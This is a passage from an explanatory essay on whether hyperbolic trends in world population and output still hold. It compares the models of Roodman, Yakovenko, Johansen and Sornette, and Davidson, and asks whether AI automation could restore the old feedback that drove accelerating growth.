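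Population growth has slowed even more. It stayed just above 2% a year from 1962 to 1973, fell to 1.1% by 2019 and is about 0.83% in 2026, according to United Nations projections. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s and puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%. Ten years earlier, the organisation had put that chance at about 30%.

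### How far below the trend?

GWP rose 13.8-fold between 1950 and 2019. If B is 0.55, the growth rate should have risen by a factor of 13.8^0.55, or about 4.2. GWP grew by 4.7% a year in the 1950s, so by 2019 it should have been growing by about 20% a year, but it grew by 2.9%. At 20% a year, GWP would double in less than four years.

That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because the 1950s were a boom. GWP grew by only 1.8% a year from 1913 to 1950, a period with two world wars and a depression. Multiplying that rate by 4.2 gives about 7.5%, close to the 7.1% that Roodman's preferred estimates imply for 2019. So actual growth in 2019 was between a seventh and two-fifths of the trend rate, depending on the starting point.

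The next table compares actual growth in each decade with the growth predicted by applying those preferred estimates to GWP at the start of the decade. All figures are percentages per year.

| Period | GWP growth, fitted equation | GWP growth, actual | Population growth | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 1960–70 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1970–80 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
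| 1980–90 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2000–10 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 2010–19 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Growth was nearly three times the fitted rate in the 1950s and fell below it only in the 1980s. Since then the gap has widened, mostly because the fitted rate kept rising while actual growth stayed fairly flat.

### Why the break has several dates

The growth rates of population and output both stopped rising in the 1960s, but Shendruk and others date the failure of the 1960 formula to the 1990s. Population was above the formula's predictions when growth began to slow, so the predictions took about two decades to catch up.

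For output the lag is longer still. In Roodman's equation, each level of GWP implies a number of years until the explosion. If shocks are ignored, the GWP of 1950 implies an explosion in about 2071, that of 1960 in 2054 and that of 1980 in 2038. The date would have stayed the same if growth had followed the equation exactly. The postwar boom brought it forward by more than thirty years, and slow growth since 1980 has pushed it back by only about nine, to 2047. So the world economy of 2019 was still larger than the equation would have predicted from a start in 1960.

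A third date comes from the number of people added each year, which reached about 85 million in the late 1980s, was slightly above 80 million in 2019 and is about 69 million in 2026. In strictly hyperbolic growth, the yearly increase is proportional to the square of the population, so it would have more than doubled between 1987 and 2019.

The growth rate is the best of these measures for testing the equation, because the equation predicts the growth rate from the size. Totals also reflect how far growth in earlier decades ran ahead of or behind the trend. Judged by the growth rate, the trend of rising growth ended in the 1960s or early 1970s, but the change would not have been noticeable in the totals until a generation later.

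### Yakovenko's four stages

Yakovenko divides the last 12,000 years of population growth into four stages and puts the end of hyperbolic growth at about 2000. For most of this history he uses the equation

growth rate of N = 1/T + N/C

where N is population, and T and C are constants. While population is small, the constant part dominates and growth is close to exponential. Once population is large, the part proportional to N dominates and growth is close to strictly hyperbolic (B = 1).

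From 10,000 to about 3000 BCE, population grew almost exponentially, with a T of 2,800 years, or a doubling time of about 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated slowly until about 1700. The same curve covers both stages and reaches infinity only in 3130. If population had stayed on that curve, it would be about 0.8 billion today.

In Yakovenko's fit, population switched around 1693 to a faster curve of the same form, with a T of 593 years and a singularity in 2030. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000, by 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. But any two quantities that rise steeply over the same three centuries will look closely related, and coal came too late to explain the faster growth of the eighteenth century.

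The fourth stage is the departure from the hyperbola. To keep population finite, Yakovenko combines the hyperbola with a maximum:

(1/N)² = (1/N_hyperbola)² + (1/N_max)²

Far from 2030, the first term on the right is much larger, and N follows the hyperbola. In 2030 that term is zero, so N equals N_max. His best fit puts the maximum at 8.23 billion. In that fit, population then falls almost as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062.

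Yakovenko suggests that growth had to slow because the hyperbola's timescale, the number of years left before the singularity, was becoming shorter than a human life. That seems a reasonable limit on how fast births can multiply, but it doesn't require population to peak. Sergei Kapitza, a physicist who studied the same hyperbola, rounded it off differently, so that the yearly increase peaks and population levels off. Yakovenko rejects this version because Kapitza put the turning point in 2007 and later in 2000, which doesn't match 2030. But he also says that his own way of rounding the curve shifts the date towards 2030. Singularities in 2040 or 2050 fit the data up to 2000 reasonably well, and fail only when he combines them with his formula and adds the later data.

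### Will population peak in 2030?

Population has probably passed Yakovenko's maximum already. The United Nations projects 8.30 billion for July 2026. He used the World Bank's slightly lower counts, which put population at 8.062 billion in 2023. At 0.83% growth a year, that series would also have passed 8.23 billion around the start of 2026.

An error of 1% or so in the height of the peak matters because growth is very unlikely to stop soon. His curve implies growth of about 0.4% in 2026, half the projected rate, and the rate would have to fall to zero within four years. So many people are young that population would keep growing even if women had only enough children to replace their own generation, as today's large generations of children become parents. The United Nations attributes 79% of the increase it expects by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to this momentum.

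The decline after 2030 in Yakovenko's curve is even harder to believe. World population falls 29% in 32 years, whereas the United Nations expects a fall of 14% over thirty years in the 63 countries and areas where population has already peaked.

The curve also gets the past slowdown wrong. It matches population totals since 1970 to within about 5%, but its growth rate peaks at about 1.6% in the late 1990s. The real growth rate peaked above 2% about thirty years earlier and had fallen below 1.4% by the late 1990s.

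Yakovenko writes that a delay of a decade or two in the peak would not change his main findings. An earlier peak than the United Nations projects is quite possible, because its projection assumes that births will recover slightly in many countries where women now have fewer than two children, and they may not. 金羊网's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author in which population peaks at 9.0 billion in 2056, thirty years before the United Nations' peak but 26 years after Yakovenko's.

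### When richer families have fewer children

The demographic transition is the most important cause of the slowdown in population growth. Death rates fall first, especially among children, while families stay large, so population grows quickly. Birth rates then fall too, and growth slows until births and deaths are roughly equal again.

The United Nations describes this as a universal part of modern development. Women now have 2.25 children on average, compared with 3.31 in 1990.

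The demographic transition also helps explain why growth was so fast in the 1960s. Population growth rose from 0.9% a year in 1913–50 to 1.9% in the 1950s, when death rates were falling in poor countries and birth rates had hardly changed. Part of the rapid growth that seemed to confirm the hyperbolic trend therefore came from an early stage of the same transition that later brought growth below it.

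In the Malthusian regime, higher income meant more surviving children. Oded Galor and David Weil's unified growth theory, which Roodman considers perhaps the most comprehensive model of the change, explains how that link could reverse. Faster technical progress raises incomes, and at first parents use part of the extra income to have more children. Progress also makes education more valuable, eventually enough that parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Output can then keep growing without increasing the population.

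Between the 1960s and the 2010s, GWP growth fell by about 1.4 percentage points. Slower population growth directly accounts for 0.8 points of the fall, and slower growth of income per person for 0.6. This division is slightly misleading, because a fall in births at first raises the share of people who are of working age, which probably raised income per person for a while in many countries.

But the demographic transition doesn't explain why technology has not improved faster. There were 2.5 times as many people in 2019 as in 1960. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, so it should also have risen 2.5-fold. Slower population growth would have delayed further acceleration, but technology should still have grown faster because of the people already alive.

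### Harder ideas and steady growth

Falling research productivity could fill that gap. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors compared the number of researchers with the progress they made, in the American economy as a whole and in particular industries, and found that progress per researcher was falling. In their best-known example, keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

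The size of the effect depends on φ, which measures how existing technology affects further discovery. Roodman estimates φ at −3 from the American data. At that value, each doubling of technology cuts the growth that a given amount of research produces by a factor of 16, so technology could keep growing by 1% a year only if research grew by 4% a year.

In the Malthusian regime, extra output supported extra people, whose ideas could make up for the growing difficulty of discovery. Once higher incomes no longer led families to have more children, research could keep growing as fast as before only by taking a larger share of workers and income. The demographic transition and falling research productivity together explain the end of acceleration better than either does alone. However, the long-run estimate of φ is about 0.2, so this account works best if ideas became harder to find mainly in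 the last century, or if that estimate is wrong.

It also leaves a puzzle about the richest countries. Income per person in the United States has grown steadily since 1820. If research has become much less productive, the amount of research must have risen for a very long time at almost exactly the pace needed to offset the decline. Roodman sees no theory of steady growth that is as simple as the one for acceleration.

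The economist Charles Jones proposed that steady economic growth ultimately comes from steady population growth, which supplies a steadily growing number of researchers. But neither American nor world population seems to have grown steadily enough to explain constant economic growth. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, with no matching fall in the growth of income per person. World population may be more relevant, because ideas cross borders, but its growth rose from about 0.4% a year in 1820–70 to 2% in the 1960s and then nearly halved.

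More schooling and a rising share of workers in research could have made up the difference. If so, growth in the leading economies should eventually slow, since neither schooling nor the research share can rise forever. The steady growth of the past two centuries would then be a coincidence, and weak evidence about growth over the next two.

### The end of the postwar boom

A country behind the leaders can grow quickly by copying technology that already exists. After 1950 western Europe and Japan did this while rebuilding from the war. On Roodman's figures, income per person in France grew unusually fast from 1950 to 1973, at 4.0% a year, compared with 1.4% from 1870 to 1913 and 1.3% from 1973 to 2019.

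The end of this boom explains much of the fall in world growth after 1973, but not why growth is still below the trend. Catch-up growth later resumed on a larger scale in Asia, and world income per person grew by 2.6% a year between 2000 and 2010, nearly as fast as in the 1950s. The Fortune report puts 2025 growth at 4.5% in emerging and developing economies and 2.0% in advanced ones, so catch-up growth is now raising the world average.

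The departure from the hyperbola looks larger in the leading economies, which can't rely on copying others and whose growth has hardly accelerated at all. As fast-growing countries come closer to them, world growth could slow further. Roodman describes convergence to 2.5% a year or less as the natural forecast for someone who looks at present conditions and leaves out the long-run record.

### Was the singularity cancelled?

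Scott Alexander argues in his essay *1960* that the singularity "got cancelled" when population stopped accelerating. He plots how long the world economy took to double at each date. The doubling times were on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but they stopped falling around 1960. He explains that a richer world used to support more people, some of whom had new ideas. Industry instead turned extra wealth into machines, and because "tractors can't invent things," growth could continue but no longer speed up.

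Alexander calls the essay very speculative and credits most of the good ideas to Paul Christiano. Its central point, that growth lost a feedback loop, agrees well with the evidence on births. His claim that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961 is less convincing, because for more than a decade afterward population grew faster than the 1960 formula predicted. He also expects growth to stay constant if population merely stops growing hyperbolically. In Kremer's simple model, however, growth would still speed up as population rose. Alexander mentions that discoveries get harder, but his argument depends on this more than the essay suggests.

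He suggests that AI might replace the broken link, in which case "cancelled" would be too strong a word.

### Or is this a pause?

Roodman finds it hard to rule out that steady growth in the leading economies is a temporary deviation, perhaps a century long, from a path that is still accelerating. His model readily allows for such deviations. Starting from GWP in 1980, his preferred estimates give a median of roughly $160 trillion for 2019, more than twice the actual $74 trillion, but about one in five simulated paths ends below the actual figure. Starting from 1960, the median for 2019 is only a little over $50 trillion, which is less than actual GWP.

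Those odds are too generous, because the model overstates recent shocks and assumes that growth returns to the fitted rate immediately after a slow decade. But a fall in births reduces the number of parents a generation later, so the slowdown in population growth will probably continue.

GWP doubled 3.1 times between 1960 and 2019, out of about 15.5 doublings since 10,000 BCE. Measured in doublings, the period is therefore a fifth of the record, although the slowdown looks like a blip when measured in years, since sixty years is only about 0.5% of that time. The data for this period are also far better than for the rest. With B = 0.55, 3.1 doublings should have made growth 3.3 times as fast. Instead it slowed, and comparing the 1960s with the 2010s gives a B of about −0.2.

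That estimate starts at the peak of a boom. Comparing 1870–1913 with the 2010s avoids this problem and gives about 0.15, which still implies some acceleration, but much less than the long-run fit does.

Growth has slowed for long periods before. If the ancient figures are right, GWP grew by 0.13% a year in the last millennium BCE and by only 0.04% a year in the following thousand years, before speeding up again. Output rose by about half during that slowdown, or 0.6 of a doubling. The present slowdown has been much shorter, but output has already gone through five times as many doublings during it.

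Whether to measure the slowdown in years or in doublings of the economy depends on its cause. If growth responds directly to the size of the economy, three doublings without acceleration are strong evidence that B has fallen. If growth depends on how families and institutions adjust to wealth, the record since 1960 covers only two or three generations of a single worldwide change. That record is enough to reject a constant B of 0.55 for the present economy, but it is much weaker evidence that growth will never accelerate again.

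## Do the fits imply a coming singularity?

None of the researchers who fitted these curves expects output to become infinite. Some expect growth to become far faster than it is today, and others conclude only that the world economy is less stable than recent decades suggest. An argument that output cannot become infinite may not refute either of these claims.

Writers on AI often call growth "explosive" above 30% a year, a rate that doubles output in about 2.6 years. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives explosive growth this century a good chance. Christiano thought growth would most likely speed up again eventually, though he didn't think any particular version of that future was very likely. Roodman puts more weight on instability. In his plain-language companion, he describes three possible futures: explosion, implosion through environmental damage or an AI disaster, and some mixture of the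 two, which he thinks most likely. Johansen and Sornette predict that humanity will go through an abrupt and irreversible change around 2052.

### Why the dates fall in this century

Several fits to quite different data put the singularity in the middle decades of this century, which looks like independent confirmation.

| Fit | Series | Data end | Explosion date | Years from last data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
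| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | 1958 | 2026 ± 5.5 | 69 |
| Johansen and Sornette, smooth curve | Population | 1998 | 2078 | 80 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | Population | 1998 | 2052 ± 10 | 54 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | Dow Jones share index | 2000 | 2053 | 53 |
| Roodman | GWP | 2000 | 2031 | 31 |
| Roodman | GWP | 2019 | 2047 ± 16 | 28 |
| Roodman | Population | 2019 | 2175 (standard error 48) | 156 |

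The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The number of years left before the singularity equals 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate, so growth of 2% to 4% a year leaves between 25 and 100 years if B is between 0.5 and 1. A hyperbola that matches the modern growth rate will therefore usually reach infinity within about a century of its last observation, whatever the ancient data look like. Roodman's population fit is the exception because its fitted growth rate for 2019 is only 1.2%, which leaves about 150 years with a B of 0.56.

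The formula also shows why the dates keep moving. If growth stays at 3% a year and B is 0.55, the explosion is always about 61 years away, so its projected date moves one year later every year. Roodman's fits to GWP have behaved much like this. The projected explosion was 31 years away with data up to 2000 and 28 years away with data up to 2019, so the remaining time fell by only three years over a nineteen-year period.

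The predicted dates vary between fits by much more than the stated margins of error, and this variation is a better guide to the real uncertainty. When Johansen and Sornette added oscillations to their curve, the date moved by 26 years, even though the population figures were the same. Roodman's four versions of the GWP series give dates from 2041 to 2073.

### Waves that get shorter

Johansen and Sornette worked on earthquakes, material failure and stock market crashes before they turned to world population. In those subjects a quantity sometimes accelerates towards a breaking point in waves, each shorter than the last. They thought history might follow the same pattern, so that its booms and slumps were part of the structure and not just noise. Their formula for population is a hyperbola with a wave added:

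N = a + (t_c − t)^(−m) × [b + c·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) + q)]

The constant m sets how steeply population rises, c sets the size of the waves, ω sets how quickly they shorten, and q sets where they start. The waves get closer together as t approaches t_c because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time left. In the best fit, t_c is 2056 and ω is 6.3, so each wave lasts about 37% as long as the one before. In a second solution, t_c is 2079.

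To see how firm the date was, they refitted the formula to eight versions of the data. They cut one, two or three points from the beginning or the end, and in one version they added the count of 6 billion people for 1999. Seven versions gave dates within 2052 ± 10. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, gave a date outside that range, and they left it out when setting the range.

These versions share most of their data, so the ten-year margin mainly shows that dropping a few points doesn't matter much. The waves are harder to believe. They amount to about 8% of the underlying curve, far less than HYDE's margin of error for any date up to 1700. Fewer than four waves fit between the year 0 and 1998, and two-thirds of the first one falls between the first two data points, which are a thousand years apart. Adding the waves cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size, but it took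 three extra constants, and Johansen and Sornette acknowledged that their data set was small.

They also report that world output is heading for a singularity at the same date, but they didn't estimate that date from output. They fixed it at 2040, 2050 and 2060 in turn, and all three dates fitted reasonably well. They applied the power law to the logarithm of output rather than to output itself, so their curve for the economy is far more explosive than Roodman's.

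Fitting the Dow Jones index gave a singularity date of 2053, close to the one for population. The date depended on selecting among the fits, since most had implausible constants and only five met the paper's criteria. The chosen curve had the index reaching 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, a forecast that came with advice to take it with a "hand-full of salt". The Dow first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

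A late addition to the paper cites Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou, who fitted a similar pattern to the dates of fourteen economic crises from 6500 BCE to 1975. Their fit converges on 2080 ± 30. Johansen and Sornette found the agreement striking. However, historians know far more about recent crises than ancient ones, so it is easy to produce a list that gets denser towards the present, and any such list will converge near the present.

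### A change of regime

Their interpretation has held up better than their date for the singularity. They argue that singularities never occur in nature, and that a singularity in a model marks the point where the model stops working and something else takes over, much as water behaves differently once it reaches boiling point. Real systems also smooth out the singularity. For example, a coin spinning down on a table wobbles faster and faster, in theory without limit, until friction abruptly stops it.

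On this view, the fall in population growth since about 1970 is part of the transition. The growth rate peaked about 80 years before the predicted date. That gap is about 4% of the two thousand years they studied, which they considered small enough to count as rounding. They also thought no ordinary invention could prevent the change, since inventions drive the acceleration.

They sketched several outcomes. Environmental damage might bring a deep recession, or a wealthy minority might shut itself off from everyone else. Industry might adapt to ecological limits, perhaps as people came to value knowledge and art over material goods. Settling other planets might start a new acceleration, with its own singularity centuries later.

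A range that wide makes the claim very hard to test, because faster growth would count as the approach to the singularity and slower growth as the rounding. If the change of regime is the fall in birth rates, it is already well under way, and the date of 2052 adds little. The general point is still sound. A curve that reaches infinity must stop matching the data before it gets there, and the fit can't show what follows.

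### What Roodman thinks the equation leaves out

Roodman quotes Johansen and Sornette on this and, in the technical paper, names three things that would make his own equation fail.

The equation treats growth as continuous, while real investments and inventions take time to spread. He illustrates the difference with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, it adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy then adds four units to each input, making six, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Two more generations bring output to 1,764 and then to about 3.3 million. Output never becomes infinite, but the example gives little support to doubts that growth could become explosive.

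The equation also fixes how people divide output between consumption and investment. This assumption may be harmless when an economy grows steadily, but it is much less believable when output multiplies within a few years, because people would notice and change how they spent and saved.

The third omission is that production needs a flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior, and neither source will grow with the economy. This rules out infinite output, unless people come to value things that take no energy to produce, a possibility Roodman calls academic. But sunlight at the earth's surface carries more than 4,000 times as much energy as people use today. If output needed the same energy per dollar as it does now, the path that explodes in 2047 would not use all that sunlight until three or four months before the explosion date. Pollution, heat and shortages of materials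 would presumably limit growth sooner. Even so, an economy could grow very fast for a long time before reaching a limit of this kind.

Roodman built a simulation to show how natural resources could turn an explosion into a collapse. He modified his example of an economy that barely changes for thousands of years and then explodes, so that resources replenish themselves by 0.1% a year and production uses them up. At first the economy is so small that resources slowly accumulate, and the explosion comes about a thousand years earlier as a result. Then output surges, resources plummet, and output falls to zero.

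The simulation shows that growth in a model can accelerate for millennia without output ever reaching infinity, so the absurdity of infinite output is no reason to reject every model in which growth speeds up. The simulation isn't a forecast. Roodman hoped it was unrealistic, because nobody in it economises, looks for substitutes or cleans anything up. The collapse follows from the assumption that production destroys something it can't do without, and the long history of GWP contains no evidence about whether that is true.

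### How much weight should the long record get?

Roodman presents his model as an outside view, a forecast based on the statistics of past cases without the details of the case at hand. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that forecasters do better when they add such a view to their detailed knowledge. Roodman argues that giving the model even a little weight should make forecasters take extreme outcomes more seriously, though he doesn't want it to replace conventional forecasts.

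Suppose someone expects output to grow by 3% a year, from $74 trillion in 2019 to about $168 trillion in 2047, but gives Roodman's model a weight of 5%. Under that model, output has a 50% chance of exploding by 2047, so the combined chance is 2.5%. If "explosion" means output of 100 times the 2019 level instead of infinity, that chance adds $184 trillion to the average forecast, more than doubling it, but hardly changes the median.

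If a forecaster gives any weight above zero to a model in which output becomes infinite, the average forecast is infinite too. Roodman mentions this, but it is the weakest part of the argument because it relies on output actually becoming infinite, which nobody believes. The argument still supports a more modest claim, that the chance of very fast growth rises in proportion to the weight on the model, so the forecaster still has to decide what that weight should be.

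This outside view also has less evidence behind it than the usual kind, because the world economy has only one history, whereas a planner estimating how late a railway will be can look at hundreds of earlier railways. Roodman himself warned against relying on the label "outside view", since it also applies to a model of growth in separate jumps and to a forecast based on colonies of bacteria.

Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, at first held roughly Roodman's position, thinking that the accelerating model had the better theory behind it. He came to prefer semi-endogenous models, such as the one Charles Jones fitted to long-run data. In these models ideas get harder to find, and growth can accelerate while extra output leads to extra people, hold steady once it doesn't, and gradually slow if population levels off.

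The disagreement is mainly about whether more output still produces more people. Davidson says this link ended around 1880, and thinks Roodman's forecast in effect depends on it still holding. The equation for GWP doesn't include population, and Roodman's fuller model can produce explosive growth without population growth. But Davidson thinks explosive growth without population growth requires more extreme assumptions, which are hard to reconcile with a century in which growth hasn't exploded.

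His other objection is that the model jumps immediately to about 7% growth, at a time when rich countries at the technological frontier were growing by about 2%. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and another 1.8 doublings lead to 24%, so in doublings the model starts about halfway to explosive growth. It also skips the slower half, since each doubling takes less time than the one before.

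Davidson tried forcing the model to start from lower growth rates:

| Growth in 2020 | Median date at which growth reaches 30% a year |
|---|---|
| About 7% (original) | 2043 |
| 3.5%, the recent world average | about 2075 |
| 2%, the recent frontier rate | 2110 to 2140, depending on method |

The simplest of his methods multiplies the model's growth rate by two-sevenths at every step. Because recent decades may have been unusually slow, he didn't claim that this made the model better, but he gave the adjusted dates more weight than the originals. The adjusted dates seem more sensible, because a forecast for the next few decades should at least start from the world's actual growth rate.

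Garfinkel discounts the forecast for a different reason in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He concludes that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than people might otherwise suppose, since the faster growth of modern times may have been a single transition. Karnofsky doubts that this changes much. He guesses on Cold Takes that a good replacement for Roodman's extrapolation would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. Hanson's growth modes, for instance, also end in a very fast economy.

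If growth has jumped just twice, with farming and with industry, a crude estimate of the chance of another jump by 2100 depends on whether we count in doublings of output or in years. On Roodman's figures, output has doubled about 20 times in the last million years, or ten doublings per jump. At 3% growth a year, it would double about three more times by 2100, which gives roughly a 28% chance of another jump. Counting in years, two jumps in 12,000 years give a chance of about 1%. Two jumps are too few to show which way of counting is right, and neither calculation gives the size of the next jump. But rejecting the smooth hyperbola doesn't by itself make another acceleration unlikely.

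### Machines in place of children

Davidson's objection would not apply if higher output could once again produce more workers and researchers. In that case, he would trust Roodman's model more than the semi-endogenous ones. Advanced AI is the most obvious way for that to happen. A richer world no longer has more children, but it can build more computers, and if these can do research and other work, the old feedback loop would return.

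A pair of cases in Johansen and Sornette's paper shows how much this could change, although they were writing about people. In the first case, the number of workers is fixed. Technology A and capital K grow according to

dA/dt = b·A^φ·K^β  
dK/dt = s·A^(1−α)·K^α

As before, φ measures how existing technology affects further discovery. β measures how much extra capital helps research, α is capital's share in production, and b and s are constants. A singularity requires φ + β to exceed 1. With Roodman's long-run estimate of 0.2 for φ, β would have to exceed 0.8. With his estimate of −3 from recent American data, β would have to exceed 4, which is hardly plausible because doubling capital would then make research more than 16 times as productive.

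In the second case, workers L multiply in step with capital, as population did in the Malthusian regime:

dA/dt = a·L^(β+γ)·A^φ  
dL/dt = c·L·A^(1−α)

Here γ measures how much extra workers help research, and a and c are constants. The number of workers now grows exponentially even if technology stands still, and every improvement in technology raises their growth rate. The equations now give a singularity even when φ is −3, because the supply of researchers can grow fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

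An economy in which machines could do every job would resemble the second case, while one in which they only helped human researchers would be closer to the first. But the equations leave out land, energy and minerals, and fixed resources can stop the acceleration if their share is large enough, as in Roodman's own example. The equations also assume that machines can replace workers completely, and whether machines can do so is the main question about AI and economic growth.

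*Explosive growth from substitution* compares the possible effect of AI with the Industrial Revolution. It argues that growth could take off then because technology let people substitute other inputs for land, which had held production back, and that AI might now do the same for labour. We can tell little from current data about how close this is. The biggest unknown is how much human labour still goes into making and running AI itself, and there has been no serious research on that.

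Partial automation might be enough for very fast growth. In the simulations behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. For growth to exceed 30% a year, AI must automate roughly 50% to 70% of those tasks. The researchers were surprised that such large effects appeared so early in the automation process.

Simple arithmetic shows why the speed of automation matters as well as the share. If machines did 30% of tasks for nothing and people moved to the other 70%, each remaining task would have 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as many workers. Output could then rise by about 43%. Spread over two years, that is nearly 20% a year, but over twenty years it is only 1.8%. Keeping growth high would require further automation or a steady increase in the number of machines. (This is much simpler than Epoch's model, which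 also includes investment.)

Davidson lists other facts that would matter: how hard it is to make AI more capable, what it costs to run an AI worker, how quickly returns to machine research diminish, and whether people are willing to hand tasks over. Estimates of GWP since 10,000 BCE don't measure any of these. The long-run fits may show how strong the old feedback was, but not when a new one will begin or whether it will be as strong. The model's forecast of explosive growth around 2043 already assumes that the feedback is working, so it is circular to argue that only AI could cause this growth and that AI must therefore arrive by then.

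*How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* works out when "transformative AI" would arrive if the model were right, but advises against using the model as a forecast. It suggests a more limited use, which is to answer people who think the projected growth would be out of line with history.

### Is the Industrial Revolution a precedent?

That smaller role can also be challenged. The usual argument is that growth has already increased many times over, so it could do so again. Tamay Besiroglu takes this side in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, saying that acceleration on this scale is perhaps "something of a historical norm". He adds that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year.

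Catch-up growth shows that factories, cities and institutions can change that fast, but it is weaker evidence about how fast the leading economies could grow.

Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, notes that income per person in Britain grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times as fast. At first glance, a tenfold increase in growth today, to about 20% a year, would be no stranger than that earlier acceleration.

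Clancy thinks this is misleading because growth used to vary a lot from year to year. Ten times the old average was only 0.7%, and years with at least that much growth were fairly common at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Average growth then rose to the level of what had been an ordinary good year. Years with ten times today's average growth are much rarer, so a lasting rise to that level would be a bigger break with experience. Clancy also measures the old acceleration relative to the usual yearly variation. A change of the same relative size today would raise growth in the leading economies to about 2.8% a year.

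This is a good answer to the claim that someone in 1700 would have found modern growth as incredible as people now find 20%, but it is less convincing as a measure of what an economy can do. Early income figures fluctuate because of bad harvests, plagues and gaps in the records, and it isn't clear why a lasting change in growth should be proportional to such swings. The lasting change also had an effect that no single good year could have. At 0.07% a year, income rises by 7% in a century, and at 1.02% it almost triples.

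The size of the precedent also depends on the dates chosen. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry (2022) estimates that income per person grew 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870, less than a fourfold increase in the growth rate. Growth in total world output, which Roodman's model describes, rose much more, from about 0.1% a year between 1 CE and 1700 to 3.1% between 1913 and 2019. Part of that rise came from faster population growth, which AI would have to replace with something else.

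### What forecasters expect now

Forecasts that start from present conditions vary almost as much as the historical ones, mainly because they assume different things about what AI will be able to do. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects some of the highest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has said growth could be 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which OODA Loop takes to mean growth of 100% a year.

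Estimates of what generative AI will add to American productivity are far lower. In a study cited by the bank BMO, the Congressional Budget Office assumes an extra 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade, which would make output about 1% higher by 2036. Researchers at Anthropic first estimated that current models could add 1.8 points a year to growth in output per worker, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026. The budget office's figure is for productivity after allowing for capital, so the two aren't quite comparable. An extra 1.1 points a year would make output about 12% higher after ten years, while growth of 12.5% a year would more than triple output over the same period.

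Anthropic's researchers and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, aren't necessarily contradicting each other. The researchers asked what existing models could add as more people used them, while Amodei was talking about more capable models. BMO points out that the company also has an interest in optimistic estimates.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a different kind of evidence in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). He told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026 to expect rapid change. He cited AI systems that had begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes on their own, and wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". He wasn't referring to a date in a fitted equation. Progress of this kind bears directly on whether machines can supply new ideas, but the loop affects economic growth only if those ideas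 raise output and that output pays for more machines.

So far there is little sign of a coming singularity in the economic data. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, follows 12 indicators of a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. As of 1 July 2026, it reported "no decisive evidence of transformation".

On the path that explodes in 2047, the world economy would be growing by about 8% a year in 2026, but the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1%. This gap counts more heavily against the historical extrapolation than against the forecasts about AI, because a forecaster who expects AI to take over most work in the 2030s wouldn't necessarily expect 8% growth yet.
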